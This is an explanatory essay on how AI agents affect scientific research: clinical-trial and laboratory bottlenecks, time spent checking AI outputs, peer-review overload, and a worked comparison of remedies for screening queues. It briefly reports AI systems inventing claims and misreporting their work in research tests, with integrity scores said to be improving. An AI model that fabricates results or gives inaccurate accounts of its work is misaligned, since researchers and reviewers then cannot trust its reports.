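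Clinical trial volunteers are among the scarcest resources, and Tomašev and colleagues point out that personalised medicine could spread them more thinly. Suppose a trial of a general treatment needs 400 patients. If an agent divides the disease into ten subtypes and finds an equally effective drug for each, the ten trials need 4,000 patients. The number of patients a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the drug's effect, so if the new drugs worked twice as well, each trial would need only 100 patients. The ten trials would still need 1,000 patients, and those with the rarest subtype may be very hard to find.

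Existing data can reduce the number of experiments needed but cannot replace experiments entirely. For example, if doctors prescribed a drug mainly to healthier people, health records might show that patients who took it lived longer. An agent could find this correlation in minutes, but a trial would still have to establish whether the drug caused the difference.

The laboratory is the main constraint for only some scientists, however. According to Gamble, nearly a quarter of those surveyed said they were constrained by physical experiments or data collection, and closer to a third said so in the physical sciences and engineering. New laboratories would probably help the others less.

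Expert attention is scarce in every field. Celik and Al-Hashimi (2026) note in *The Socratic PAUSE* that AI can turn a tentative question into hypotheses, methods, code and interpretations within minutes, while an expert needs much longer to evaluate them. The expert also has to check more than the conclusions. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead Co-Scientist, says in the DeepMind essay that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an entire output.

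So far, checking uses up only part of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a tenth of that time checking its outputs, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The average saving was just under seven hours a week, a quarter of which is about an hour and three-quarters. That average covers only scientists who reported a net saving, according to Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026).

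*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists had sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on about a third of their requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. These figures do not show whether the scientists checked enough, because they may have checked many of the other answers outside the chat, where the study could not count those checks.

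### What checks and good writing can show

Most of the evidence suggests that automated checks written as fixed code catch only the errors they were designed to find. Yang's Judge Agent, for example, approved epidemic models that solved their equations correctly but left out lockdowns. This limit does not apply to all automated checks, because reviewers built on language models sometimes find faults that nobody listed in advance, though they also raise many false alarms.

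A harder problem is a study that passes every check but could never have answered its question. The PCR plate with three wells per batch, for example, can be reported accurately and still be too small. *Autonomous Research Agents* describes such studies as a common weakness of current systems, which often leave out power analysis (calculating how much data a study needs to detect an effect of a given size) and pre-registration (recording the main comparison before seeing the results). When systems do check whether a hypothesis is testable, they tend to look at its wording, such as whether it is specific enough.

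Newer models report their work more accurately, as the rising integrity scores in *Into the Unknown* show. This is good evidence that misreporting will become less common. But no paper in that test met the scientists' standard for a successful study, so the honesty of reports and the quality of research may not improve at the same rate.

Good writing used to give reviewers a rough idea of how much care had gone into a paper. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) tested this with manuscripts from three online archives. Among papers written without AI, those with more complex writing tended to do better in peer review, but among papers written with the help of a language model, they tended to do worse. A reviewer who still treats sophisticated prose as a good sign will therefore tend to favour the weaker AI-assisted papers.

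Losing this signal matters less if it was never a good one, and peer review was already unreliable before language models. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues cite findings that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of decisions and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Editors who can no longer rely on the writing may instead favour well-known authors and universities, which would make it harder for newcomers to publish sound work.

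### Pressure on journals and regulators

METR estimates that the length of tasks leading models can complete has doubled about every four months in recent years, or eightfold each year. Few institutions change that quickly, and many journals already have more papers than they can review.

*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study of one journal whose submissions rose 42% after the release of ChatGPT. Much of the increase came from manuscripts that showed strong signs of AI assistance. In *Manuscript rejected for lack of reviewers* (December 2026), Turner described how a journal that had run out of reviewing capacity rejected his team's paper without review. Turner had reviewed 13 manuscripts for a different journal in the previous six months.

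Institutions can expand peer review quickly, but finding enough reviewers with the right expertise is harder. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence received nearly 29,000 submissions to its 2026 conference, about twice as many as the year before. It also tripled its programme committee to 28,000 people, according to Verma (2026) in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, so the number of committee members per paper rose by about half. However, Kirgis and colleagues report that rapid growth at AI conferences has led to more reviews by people who do not know the subject well.

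Drug regulation changes slowly, partly for good reasons. Kapoor and colleagues use it to criticise two common views of AI. Some people expect superintelligence to cure nearly all diseases soon, and they give little thought to clinical trials. Others point to the trials and treat the matter as settled. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the next question is whether drug testing can become faster, for example through more use of computer simulation. They expect human and organisational change to set the pace of AI's effects, but they also value existing institutions as a source of stability. A regulator that refuses to approve an untested drug both slows progress and prevents harm.

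### When untested results do harm

Many hypotheses will wait to be tested. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) observes that scientists are unlikely to pay for a test of an AI-generated hypothesis without good reason to expect a result. In the drug example, a nine-year queue would harm patients by delaying the drugs that work. No patient would be harmed by a false result, provided that regulators still require trials.

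The danger is greater where people can use a result without testing it first. Of the candidates that pass the screen, 70% do not work, so anyone who treated a pass as a discovery would usually be wrong. The errors also compound when one result builds on another. If a researcher combined two independent candidates from the queue, the chance that both worked would be about 9% (0.3²). An agent that searches the literature for its next idea could easily combine untested claims in this way if it is unclear from the papers it finds which claims have been tested.

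Scenario models are the hardest to validate. A government deciding on a vaccination programme has to act before anyone can compare the projections with the epidemic's actual course. More agents will produce more projections without making any of them easier to test.

### Comparing the remedies

The table uses the screening example to roughly compare some of the remedies. The agent proposes 10,000 candidates a month and 5% of them work, except in the last row, where a rule limits the agent to 1,000.

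| Change | Candidates sent to the laboratory each month | Time needed to test them | Working drugs found each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 10 months | 40 |
| Twice the laboratory capacity | 1,350 | 5 months | 80 |
| Screen wrongly passes 5% instead of 10% | 875 | 6.5 months | 62 |
| Laboratory tests only the 135 highest-scoring candidates | 135 | 1 month | About 115 |
| Agent may propose only 1,000 candidates | 135 | 1 month | 40 |

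**More laboratory capacity** is expensive, but it brings a proportional gain even if no one can predict which candidates will work. Google DeepMind recommends that governments invest in existing public facilities, rent out time on them, and build automated laboratories. The US National Science Foundation has put $100 million towards a national network of such laboratories.

**Better ranking** gives the best result in the table, but the figure of 115 depends on the strong assumption that the simulation scores each candidate, and that the scores of working and useless drugs follow two bell curves of equal width. The original pass rates of 80% and 10% put the averages of these curves about 2.1 standard deviations apart. Raising the pass mark until only 135 candidates remain removes nearly all the useless drugs. It also discards 385 of the 500 working ones, which may be acceptable when the laboratory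 could not have tested them anyway.

Under that assumption, having many more candidates helps a laboratory of fixed size because it can choose from a larger pool. The benefit disappears if the quality of the candidates falls far enough. If only 1% of the 10,000 work, the 135 highest-scoring candidates include about 41 working drugs, almost the same number the laboratory found when the agent proposed 1,000 better candidates. A simulator's errors also do the most damage at very high scores, as in the climate-policy search that rewarded impossible temperatures.

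Real rankings of hypotheses are much less accurate than the one in this example. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, collected ratings from 6,749 scientists of hypotheses that language models had generated from puzzles in the scientists' own papers. These ratings agreed only weakly with those of automated evaluators. A model trained on the scientists' ratings ranked the ideas better, so automated ranking can improve. However, the ratings are experts' opinions rather than test results, and a model that learns to imitate them may also learn to reject ideas that are unusual but correct.

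Someone also has to decide which criteria the ranking should use. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) recommends weighing a candidate's plausibility and the resources needed to test it against how much a result would reduce uncertainty. Suppose a safe idea has an 80% chance of being right, would be worth 1 unit if right, and takes a week to test. A bold idea has a 5% chance, would be worth 100 units, and takes four weeks. The bold idea has the higher expected value per week, 1.25 units compared with 0.8, but a ranking by plausibility alone would put it below the safe one. About half of the scientists in the Codreanu survey said AI already encouraged safer projects in their own work.

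**Limits on output** shorten the queue but don't lead to more drugs unless they make people choose their best candidates. In practice, such limits apply to papers. The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before peer review, now accepts at most two submissions a month from each person (Elise Cutts, 2026, *Publishing a paper a week is a bad thing, actually*). The decision has intensified the debate about how to protect the scientific literature from low-quality AI output, according to Jones (2026) in *How can research platforms deal with the ‘slop’ deluge?* The cap still allows 24 papers a year, so it mainly affects people who submit in bulk, and it applies regardless of how careful the papers are.

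AI-assisted peer review would save experts' attention rather than laboratory time. Google DeepMind suggests starting with objective tasks such as detecting errors, and asking authors to publish short records of the prompts and outputs behind their main findings. Many journals and funders ban reviewers from using AI, but secret use is common, according to the essay. Allowing open use under clear rules would at least let editors measure how well it works.

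The main objection is that authors can adapt to an automated reviewer, which Ananya reports is already a problem in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* (2026). If many journals used the same model, an author who learned how to satisfy it could get the same flawed paper past all of them. Having a human make the final judgement would reduce that risk but save less time. A reviewer with access to the code might find that a simulation had used the wrong force field, but no reviewer could tell from a paper which of the 135 candidates would work in a patient.
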